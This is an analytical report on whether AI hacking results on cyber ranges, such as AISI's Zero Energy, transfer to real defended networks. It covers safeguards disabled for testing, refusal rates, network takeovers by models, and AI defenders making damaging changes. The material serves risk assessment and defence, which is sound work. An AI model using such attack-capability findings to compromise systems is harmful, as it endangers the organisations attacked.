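The researchers never ran the same ranges with the defences off, so the experiment does not isolate the defences' effect. Comparing defended ranges with undefended ones would not help much, because they also differ in size, layout and required skills. GPT-5.5's 31.7% is therefore a success rate on a partly defended benchmark, and nobody can tell from this experiment whether it would have been 35% or 80% without the defences.

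The honeypot alerts are also hard to interpret because the agents had instructions to work aggressively and keep moving. As on AISI's ranges, they lost no points for setting off an alarm.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* provides some evidence that telling a model to be stealthy would not have been enough to keep it quiet in early 2026. Its attacker was told to be stealthy but still made thousands of login attempts and set off thousands of alerts. The researchers warn that they have probably overestimated how well defenders detect attacks because this attacker was so noisy.

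### How well AI defenders represent security teams

An AI defender is cheaper than a human team and easier to use in repeated tests, but it could perform better or worse than the people who protect a live network.

The defenders on the commercial ranges had administrator access to everything, could act without asking permission, and were already at work when the attack began. A real security team may have to watch thousands of machines, has to consider how shutting down a server would affect customers, and may not know that an intruder is already inside. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a defender who arrives after the attacker.

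In other ways the test was harder for the defender than real life would be. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare a network full of default passwords and leftover malware, whereas a competent company would have had months or years. The AI defenders also made serious mistakes. One Opus defender caused five incidents through overly aggressive changes, and another left a readable password on a machine it was trying to protect. Human teams make mistakes too, but these experiments had no human team for comparison.

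The small number of runs also limits the conclusions. Across both studies, attackers took over machines in all 12 defended enterprise runs and in none of the 12 military runs while the defender was active. If the runs were independent, 12 failures out of 12 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 22%. More runs on the same two ranges could make this estimate more precise, but they would not show how attacks would go on other networks. All of these runs used the same attacking model, and newer models are much better at completing undefended ranges.

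Commercial interests are a further reason for caution. Most of the researchers behind *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* and *Synthetic APTs* work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the software that ran the agents. Each team also includes staff of CYBER RANGES, which supplied the commercial ranges, yet *Synthetic APTs* declares no competing interests. Both companies benefit if customers believe that ordinary tests are too easy and that AI defenders are worth buying. The papers report alias2-mini's failures in detail, including the lockout, which makes the individual results more credible. Their broader claims about the value of AI defenders need independent testing.

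## Government cyber ranges, from weakly defended to hardened

AISI, which has no defence products to sell, tested successive models during 2026 on ranges it designed. In April, the best model sometimes took over a small network with almost no protection. By December, OpenAI's newest models were succeeding every time against a network that security experts had hardened and reviewed. Nobody was defending either network. Britain's NCSC has nevertheless drawn conclusions about real companies from the later result, and AISI thinks it supports OpenAI's decision to give these models its highest cyber risk rating.

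### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network, begins just after the intruder gains access. A chain of planted weaknesses leads from there to full takeover. AISI acknowledged that its ranges at the time had no defenders, defensive tooling or penalty for triggering alerts.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Linking the steps of a long attack seems to have been harder for it than solving difficult puzzles one at a time, even without defences.

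AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself once it had access to them. AISI expected undefended ranges to stop being useful for telling the best models apart, and said it would build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

The later version succeeded in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the earlier version, but ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as six to three would have happened about 37% of the time. Results on Cooling Tower, the range with industrial equipment, give some further reason to think the improvement was real. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10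 Attempts* reports that no model had finished that range before the later version did so in three of ten attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. The same article reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts, while the news site gentic.news reports two of ten. The site also puts GPT-5.5 ahead of Mythos Preview on expert-level CTFs, by 71.4% to 68.6%. But AISI reported 73% for Mythos Preview in April, more than four points above the site's figure, so a lead of under three points is weak evidence of which model was better.

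### A network with no planted route

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest range, Zero Energy. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its security design. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate groups of Windows accounts and machines, for the corporate, management and research parts of the business. The agent started on a machine with standard hacking tools and access to the network, but no logins. Its one goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

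AISI explains that, unlike in The Last Ones, the designers planted no route to that goal. This removes a weakness of most benchmarks, whose designers make sure that an attack is possible. But if every model had failed, nobody would have known whether the models were too weak or the network was unbeatable.

AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
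| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solves | No solves |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one and doesn't include human attackers.

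The Astra models' success shows that the network could be beaten, which makes Sol's failures informative. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The jump from no successes to all successes may also exaggerate the difference in skill. In a 30-step attack with no retries, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 4% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 74%. A moderate improvement in reliability can therefore look like a new ability when testers count only finished attacks.

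However, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. According to Zorz, this work drew on cryptography and operating system internals, and AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges. This matters for transfer because an agent that only repeats known techniques needs to find a familiar weakness, and a well-run company may not have one.

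### Which defences were present

Zorz's account of AISI's technical report names these layers, though the range had other protections as well:

| Layer | Status on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Separate corporate, management and research account systems | Present |
| Single sign-on | Present |
| Dedicated workstation for administrators | Present |
| Signed or encrypted internal traffic | Present |
| Automated endpoint protection | Present |
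| Credential Guard and related Windows protections | Switched off |
| Recent security updates | Missing from September 2026 onwards |
| Security operations centre (SOC) | Absent |
| Human or AI incident response | Absent |
| Cloud identity provider | Absent |

Zero Energy's defences mostly work by blocking an attacker. Of the three features that AISI had promised in April, Zero Energy had a form of endpoint protection, which could act automatically, but no real-time incident response and no team monitoring the network. No staff were there to investigate what the endpoint protection found or to remove an intruder.

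Credential Guard is a Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets from the rest of the operating system. AISI switched it off because it did not work well with the range's nested virtual machines. An agent proved it had reached its goal by recovering a login secret, so switching the feature off could have affected the results, although nobody has measured by how much.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The network's software was therefore more than two months behind on updates by then. Many real companies are further behind, but a careful one would have installed those fixes.

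The range was also small, and it had no real users and none of the old systems that accumulate in a real company. AISI acknowledges that a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today. A small, tidy network gives an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search. GPT-5.5 did much better in Liu and colleagues' large ranges once it knew the layout, so searching a network can be a serious obstacle, and Zero Energy required little searching.

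### An accidental head start

A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no logins, but AISI says they effectively started from assumed compromise. Zero Energy therefore tested what the models could do inside a network, not whether they could break in from outside.

The error also qualifies the statement that the range had no planted route, because AISI accidentally left an opening that expert review did not catch before the test. This is realistic in one respect, since companies make configuration errors too. But if most of the successful runs depended on this opening, correcting one setting could greatly lower the success rate. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it.

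AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. This makes sense when measuring what a model can do, but a criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past them first. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, which suggests that the safeguards are a considerable obstacle.

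Other limits of the test may have made the models look weaker. AISI said that a better agent program, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results, which it called "a floor, not a ceiling". That is true of the models' ability on this network, but their success rate on a network with a security team could be well below the 100% they scored here.

### What 12 out of 12 supports

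GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its independent runs on Zero Energy, which supports a true success rate above about 78% at 95% confidence. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, which supports a rate above about 76%, or 66% if the interrupted run counts as a failure.

These figures describe repeated attacks on one network. More runs would raise the limit but add no information about other networks, whose weaknesses may differ. Even if Zero Energy had been chosen at random from all hardened networks, beating one network out of one would support only the conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra could beat more than about 5% of them.

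Both models also had perfect scores on Zero Energy, but they could perform very differently against a security team because GPT-6 Astra usually took almost three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra. If defenders had a 10% chance per hour of noticing and evicting the intruder, a 15.4-hour attack would avoid eviction 20% of the time, and a 42.6-hour attack 1% of the time. With a 1% chance per hour, the figures would be 86% and 65%. This calculation assumes that both models are equally noticeable in any given hour, but a faster agent may well be easier to notice.

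### Newer ranges with basic protections

Zero Energy is better protected than many real networks. Another new AISI range, Doing Life, is closer to a small organisation that follows standard advice. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every machine in Doing Life has real-time antivirus software, and that the designers disabled weaker login methods and required signed network traffic.

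AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and AISI uses it to represent the best closed models of that month. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on the Doing Life range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither model finished Zero Energy.

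Kimi's three successes against Mythos 5's two are no evidence that Kimi is better, and only weak evidence that the models are equal. The results are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65% for Kimi and 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. AISI's finding is more convincing because the two models also performed comparably on the other new ranges.

Basic protections seem to have helped. Mythos 5 finished Doing Life in two of ten attempts, whereas the older Mythos Preview finished the weakly defended Last Ones in six of ten. The two networks differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap. Still, most attempts on Doing Life failed, even though the models used were near the frontier a few months earlier. Nobody has published Astra's result on this range, which would show whether the protections still make a difference against the strongest models.

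A successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker with a 30% success rate would spend about $140 per success, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 on the harder network.

Looking only at the scores understates the concern, because AISI had to disable the safeguards on Mythos 5 but ran Kimi as released, and Kimi refused nothing. Safeguards are therefore not a difference between the laboratory and a real attack using Kimi, and anyone who downloads the model can have the ability that AISI measured.

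### From Zero Energy to real companies

On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into "a proportion" of British company networks, as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. It considered this most likely for networks that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government scheme of basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It added that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today.

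Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also based the judgement on the level of security that the NCSC usually sees in British companies, according to *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”* (陈, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The argument is that the models beat a network better protected than many real ones, so they could probably beat some of those too.

This is a good argument for a company whose network is weaker than Zero Energy in every relevant way, with older software, fewer internal barriers and nobody reading its alerts. The range's lack of a security team is no objection here, because the company has none either. The argument is much weaker for a company with a poorly configured network but good security staff. An agent might move through that network more easily than through Zero Energy, but the staff could remove the agent before it finished.

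Another gap in the argument is that the models were given inside access, while a real attacker has to get in first. But real attackers often get in with stolen credentials, which were a leading cause of incidents in the ransomware survey that Murray and colleagues cite. An intruder with stolen credentials starts with a working login, which the models on Zero Energy did not have.

The NCSC expects that such attacks would probably be detectable. This is plausible because AI attackers set off many alerts in the experiments with active defenders, but Zero Energy provides no evidence for it because no defenders were monitoring the range. Detection also has to lead to a response. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes the US cybersecurity agency's authorised attacks on two critical infrastructure organisations. The testers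 gained control of the whole Windows domain in both, and only one security team detected and contained the first intrusion. Two organisations are too few to estimate a detection rate, but these results are a reason not to assume that a detectable attack will fail.

The NCSC's claim is also modest, since "a proportion" of networks could mean 2% or 60%, and no result on a single range can narrow that down. Even 2% could be profitable for criminals. If a successful attack brings in $30,000 on average, as in the earlier ransomware example, and each attempt costs $168, an attacker breaks even on computing costs at a success rate of about 0.6%.

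The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, because they trail the best closed models by about four to six months. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, but cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in ability. Kimi has since provided a check on these estimates. Moonshot released it in October and published its weights in November, four to five months after Mythos 5. If GPT-6.2 Astra's lead lasts as long as AISI's July estimate, an open-weight model will match it between March and June 2027. That could happen earlier or later, but a company that plans its defences a year ahead can't count on attackers having only weaker models.

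### Does Zero Energy meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold?

Under OpenAI's definition, a model has "Critical" cyber ability if it can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

GPT-6 Astra's most impressive benchmark score, 100% on known vulnerabilities, is the least useful for the first criterion. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the score fell to 39.0% when OpenAI rebuilt the test from flaws of the previous three months. The fall suggests that the original test overstated how well the model deals with unfamiliar flaws, though the recent flaws may have been harder. Either way, both tests used flaws that someone else had already found. The working attacks on previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system come much closer to meeting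 the definition.

They are still only two kinds of product, and the definition says "many" systems. A browser or an operating system runs in a great many organisations, critical ones included, so OpenAI can reasonably argue that one such exploit reaches many systems. Outside tests give a more mixed picture. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that require finding zero-days in real software and hardware:

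| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol's scores rose slightly from easy to hard, so the labels are evidently an unreliable guide to what an AI model will find difficult. The word "hardened" in OpenAI's definition may be unreliable too, because the protections that stop human experts may differ from those that stop a model. Astra's 39% on hard real-world targets supports a high rating, but its failure on every elite challenge suggests that a model can reach OpenAI's top category and still be unable to attack the best-protected systems.

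Zero Energy is relevant to the second criterion. AISI says its results support the "Critical" rating because the Astra models, given only a high-level goal, devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target. OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra that rating by the start of September, so AISI's results were a useful outside check. The "new attack" part of the claim is well supported, because AISI had planted no attack route and saw the models develop their own techniques.

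The label "end-to-end" is harder to justify for an attack that starts with access to internal systems, because such an attack skips the break-in, where a company's outer firewalls and login checks provide most of their protection. Whether Zero Energy counts as "hardened" depends on the standard. It had more protection than most published test environments, but it lacked recent updates and one important Windows defence. Someone who reads the definition strictly could accept that the models are extremely capable and still deny that this test meets the criterion.

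Neither criterion requires the target to have staff who respond to an attack, so a "Critical" rating doesn't mean that a model could beat a company with a well-staffed security team. The rating is still a sensible basis for precautions, because OpenAI has to choose its safeguards before anyone knows how the model performs against real defenders, and people could be harmed if it waited for proof. OpenAI offers the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cyber refusals only to approved security users, and monitors its use. A company that wants to know whether its own security team could stop the model needs a test in which the agent starts outside the network and the team is on duty.

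## How real firewalls and intrusion detection perform in use

Adding a firewall or an intrusion detection system (IDS) to a test helps only if it behaves like the ones that organisations run. Deployed defences have to pick out attacks from heavy ordinary traffic, and only a few busy people read their alerts, so a simulated defence without these limits can be too strong. It can also be too weak, because deployed defences draw on records of past attacks that a laboratory lacks. Researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s, when they tested IDSs on simulated traffic.

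### The DARPA evaluations

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detection systems (IDSs) from research projects funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Real traffic is private and records of real intrusions are sensitive, so the laboratory generated both the ordinary traffic and the attacks on a simulated Air Force base network. It scored each IDS on the share of attacks it detected and the false alarms it raised. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends* (1999) describes the first round.

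Haines, Rossey and Lippmann (2001), in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, described the simulated background traffic in the DARPA evaluations as realistic. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, had found no published evidence that it was. Because false alarms come from ordinary traffic, he thought the laboratory needed to show that an intrusion detection system would raise similar false alarms on simulated and real traffic.

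The laboratory's test traffic may have been lighter and cleaner than real traffic. McHugh checked four days of the data and found average rates of 9 to 51 kilobits per second for a base that supposedly had hundreds of workstations. A single university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, as McHugh expected, an intrusion detection system in that building would raise roughly 10 to 57 times as many as in the test. Real internet traffic also contains malformed data and sudden floods from badly written software, which can look just like attacks. McHugh saw no sign that the laboratory had included them.

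The attacks were unrealistic too. Probing for weaknesses was by far the most common hostile activity at the time, but it made up only about a fifth of these attacks. Nearly all the others targeted a handful of machines, so a developer could have reduced false alarms by setting an intrusion detection system to watch only those.

McHugh left open whether any of this mattered. He relied on public documents, and the laboratory may have made unpublished checks. But he argued that experimenters who use an artificial environment must show that it did not affect the result. The same applies to AI hacking tests with simulated alarms, but none of the experiments with AI defenders compared its alerts with those of a real network.

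Even the ranking of AI models could change on different defended networks, because the models have so far been compared on only a few. McHugh quotes Stephen Moshier, an early researcher on software that picks out words in recorded speech, on a similar problem in that field. Researchers there used test recordings mainly to compare techniques, but the results changed when they switched to different recordings and became stable only with a much larger collection.

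Ten years after McHugh's critique, Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why operators rarely used detectors based on machine learning, despite many good laboratory results. They pointed to the serious consequences of errors, the great variety of normal traffic and the lack of suitable test data. These detectors also tended to report unusual activity without explaining what it meant, so operators had to work out whether it was an attack.

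### Why most alerts are false

A detector can have excellent scores and still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. If a share *p* of events is malicious, the detector catches a share *d* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of alerts that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a network has a million events a day, of which ten are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious events and has a 0.1% false-alarm rate raises about ten true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so about 1% of its alerts are real. Catching every malicious event would hardly change that share. The other rows in the table keep detection at 99% but vary the false-alarm rate or the number of malicious events.

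| Malicious events per million | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 495,000 | 500 | 99.9% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates what share of alarms would be real at a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even if the system detected every intrusion, no more than 0.001% of harmless records could trigger an alarm if two thirds of the alarms were to be real. If 0.1% of harmless records did, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring an alarm that was wrong half the time, but he based this on studies of people running industrial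 plants, because nobody had done the experiment in computer security.

The last row of the table resembles a laboratory range where the attacker produces half of all activity. Almost every alert there is real, but on a busy company network, 99% of the same detector's alerts would be false. A simulated defender on a quiet range therefore has a much easier job than a real security team.

A noisy AI agent could make the real team's job easier too. The attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* made thousands of login attempts, and if there were 10,000 malicious events in a day, 91% of the alerts would be real. But a system on the public internet also constantly receives failed attacks from other people. Alerts about those attacks are correct but don't help staff find the one attacker who is making progress.

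### What security teams' records show

Security teams rarely publish their alerts, but *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses four years of them from a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The centre's network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, with daily totals from 24,000 to 134,000. Only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack, far below even the 1% in the worked example.

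At least 27% of the alerts came from attacks that failed. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the detector correctly recognised something that the organisation had a legitimate reason to allow, such as an outdated program it had decided to keep. Security staff interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) similarly attributed most false alarms to benign triggers. Benign triggers would be hard to simulate in a laboratory because they come from the habits and compromises of a particular organisation.

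The centre had 11 known successful attacks in those four years, and the network alerts could not have revealed four of them. The team also had alerts from individual machines, which Yang and colleagues could not analyse, so it may have detected more attacks overall. Seven of 11 attacks being detectable from network alerts is compatible with a true detectable rate of about 31% to 89%, and undiscovered attacks would lower that rate.

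An intruder can become easier to notice after getting in, as an attack in November 2021 shows. The attacker entered through a misconfigured database at 3:42 a.m. and downloaded files to the server two minutes later. The server then began scanning other machines and trying to log in to them, which set off about 1,100 alerts. An intruder who only copied the server's data might have set off very few.

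*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues, 2025) covers two clients of a commercial monitoring service, a large educational institution and an IT company. Over 390 days, the detection rules produced about 30 million alerts and the service reported 42 incidents, or roughly one per 700,000 alerts. The alert total overstates the analysts' workload because it includes alerts from rules that the service had switched off for being too noisy. The service believed it had missed no incidents because no client had told it of one, but clients may have missed incidents too.

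Two of their findings suggest that a laboratory IDS could be weaker than a deployed one. Rules that look for requests to known malicious internet domains contributed to detecting 32 of the 42 incidents, partly because the larger client mainly monitored the servers that handle such requests. But a laboratory agent usually has no criminal history for such rules to match. In four incidents, the only rules that raised an alert were at most a week old. A benchmark that freezes its rules so that every model faces the same test would lack such recent rules as new attacks appeared.

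The number of alerts that people investigate is harder to establish. Teuwen and colleagues cite earlier research that found people investigate only a fraction of alerts, but give no figure. *SherAgent* (2026), which uses data from a working security team, found that analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert. At that speed, one person could handle 24 to 48 in an eight-hour day. The Illinois team had nine members, so even if all of them did nothing else, they could examine at most 432 alerts a day, under 2% of the 24,000 that arrived on a quiet day.

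The team did not necessarily ignore the other 98%. Software can group or dismiss alerts, and from 2020 the centre automatically blocked the addresses behind some of them. The total also depends on the stage at which alerts are counted. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security teams, cites reports of well over 10,000 alerts a day, but also a source that puts the median organisation at about 100 and the largest at nearly 1,000. The lower figures may include only alerts that reach a person. A tester simulating a realistic security team therefore has to decide how much filtering happens before the team sees the alerts.

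### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes the best-known figures on detection time. It sells incident response, so it benefits if organisations worry about undetected intruders. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days between break-in and discovery for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

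Fifty-two percent of the organisations first detected the intrusion themselves. Another 34% learned of it from outsiders, and 14% from the attackers, usually through a ransom demand. In nearly half of the cases, either the organisation's own defences had missed the intruder or nobody had followed up their alerts in time.

If the chance of discovery were the same in every hour, a median time to discovery of 14 days would mean about a 0.2% chance of discovery per hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so at that rate defenders would have about a 3% chance of noticing it before it finished. Of the 227 successful attacks the Illinois centre recorded over 20 years, it detected 66% on the same day, which suggests a much higher chance of early discovery.

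Neither figure is a good estimate for AI agents. Mandiant's cases leave out intrusions that nobody found, but also many that a competent team stopped without outside help. The chance of discovery isn't constant either, and an agent that sets off thousands of alerts should be easier to notice than a patient spy. The Illinois figure covers only the attacks that one organisation eventually discovered. Even so, the difference between 3% and 66% is large enough to change the conclusion of almost any calculation about whether laboratory results transfer.

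Gaps in security monitoring explain some of the longest intrusions. In cases involving a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, intruders stayed for an average of 393 days. They used network appliances that cannot run endpoint detection software. Laboratory ranges can easily leave out such appliances. Every machine in AISI's Doing Life range had antivirus software, but a real company may have devices that its security tools cannot monitor.

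*SherAgent* examined 596 alerts and found that most of the attacks behind them ended within four hours, though a few lasted up to a month. An analyst who reaches the right alert the next morning may be too late to stop the attack, even if the detection counts as timely by Mandiant's measure.

### Web application firewalls in practice

Much less is known about web application firewalls (WAFs). No published measurement appears to show what share of websites have one, or how many of those WAFs only log suspicious requests instead of blocking them.

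*BlackWatch* (2019), which proposes a way to detect attacks from inside a web application, cites a security practitioner who complains that organisations often install a WAF only to comply with payment-card rules and never configure it properly. This is one person's opinion from several years ago, but organisations do have an incentive to avoid blocking legitimate requests. A shop whose WAF blocked as many of them as ModSecurity did in the *BACGUARD* test would probably prefer to only log suspicious requests.

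Commercial WAFs may be stronger than the open-source filters in PACEbench. *Web Technologies Security in the AI Era* (2025) reports that large providers such as Cloudflare and Akamai combine their WAFs with machine-learned detection and checks for automated visitors. They also see traffic to many customers' websites, so an attack on one customer could help them recognise an attack on the next. But these features don't show how many attacks the products stop, and an agent's success rate against an open-source filter could be higher or lower than its rate against a commercial one.

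### From unprotected to closely watched

Official surveys show more clearly which defences organisations have, although the answers are self-reported. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 74% of businesses and 45% of charities had network firewalls, but only about 30% of each group monitored user activity. According to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* (2026), the same survey found that 25% of businesses had a formal incident response plan.

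Other European figures also suggest that preventive controls are more common than monitoring. EU Reporter's *93% of EU businesses apply ICT security measures* (2024) reports that 65% of EU businesses controlled access to their networks. In Spain, the national statistics office INE found that 39% of businesses had a system that monitors for suspicious activity.

In Britain, 64% of large businesses were familiar with Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme of basic protections, but only 14% of businesses in the smallest category were. Most businesses are small, so a survey average mainly describes companies without security staff. It is a poor guide to a bank or a power company, where a successful attack could do much more harm.

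Production systems differ in how well they are defended. A small company may have a firewall but nobody reading its alerts, while the Illinois centre has nine security staff and automatic blocking. Defences also vary within the centre's network, where some parts are heavily guarded and others are open to researchers anywhere in the world, so an agent's success rate there would depend on which part it attacked.

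## Authorised tests of AI agents on live systems

With the owner's permission, researchers can test an agent on a production system instead of simulating its traffic, alarms and forgotten accounts. But permission changes the test, because the owner wants to avoid damage and the staff may know that the attacker is harmless. In a 2025 test on a university network, an AI agent outperformed nine of ten human professionals, but the university's IT staff let through actions that the network's defences would normally have stopped.

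### What it can mean to "hack" a real organisation

News that AI has hacked a real organisation can refer to three different achievements. The agent may have found a flaw in source code, which requires no contact with a live system. It may have shown that a flaw can be exploited on a live service. Or it may have broken in without the defenders noticing in time to stop it.

A flaw in source code may do no harm on the live service if another control blocks its use or outsiders can't reach the affected part. Exploiting the flaw on the live service rules out both possibilities. But a tester with permission loses nothing by setting off alarms, so a successful test doesn't show whether a criminal could have done the same unnoticed.

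MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic's Mythos Finds Critical Flaws in Classified US Systems* relays an Associated Press report that the model identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during an exercise with intelligence agencies. An agent can identify vulnerabilities without getting past a working defence, so this result does not by itself show a break-in. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) says security experts advise strengthening network separation and detection, which are still useful when an attacker knows about a flaw.

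### Finding flaws in source code

Even work on source code involves two skills, finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes them in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. The evidence on exploits was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

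It was harder to tell how much better the model was at finding vulnerabilities. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits to secure their software, so they may have found more flaws simply because they searched more.

Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But curl is only one project, and a better model can't show its advantage if there are few flaws left to find.

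The British government's Project Dromos also searched source code. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that 18 departments had taken part in two pilots, in which AI helped to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories, or about 2.5 per repository. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, connects these figures to Dromos and notes that the government has published no breakdown by severity or department.

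The government's descriptions also differ slightly. Narayan referred to vulnerabilities, while the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release from the same day, mentions over a thousand "potential" ones. The difference matters because some findings posed less danger than the code alone suggested. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study of the first pilot, reports 407 findings from nine government organisations. Other controls already protected against some of them, and one team's agent downgraded a finding after discovering a backup mechanism.

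The first pilot cost £13,000 in tokens over a month, or about £32 per finding. This excludes the time people spent checking the findings, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre warned that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can validate them. The Centre also found that many leading models scan code about equally well when the task is well designed, which is consistent with Epoch AI's view of earlier models.

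The pilots found serious flaws. According to Chapman, press reports described one that could have let an outsider run malicious code on an unnamed government digital service. The case study describes what appears to be the same flaw, but places it on a machine that runs automated jobs for the service's code repository. An attacker there might have been able to steal secrets and tamper with the code. That could be very damaging, but it isn't the same as taking over the live service. The government fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

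These results are good evidence that AI can find real flaws in government software cheaply. The agents read code and didn't attack the running systems, so the results provide no evidence about how well firewalls, alarms or security staff would work against an AI attack.

### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents on the live computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets, seven publicly accessible and five reachable only through the university's VPN. The team also recruited ten professionals, paid each $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. The humans and the agents used the same type of machine and had logins with a student's permissions, so none of them started without access.

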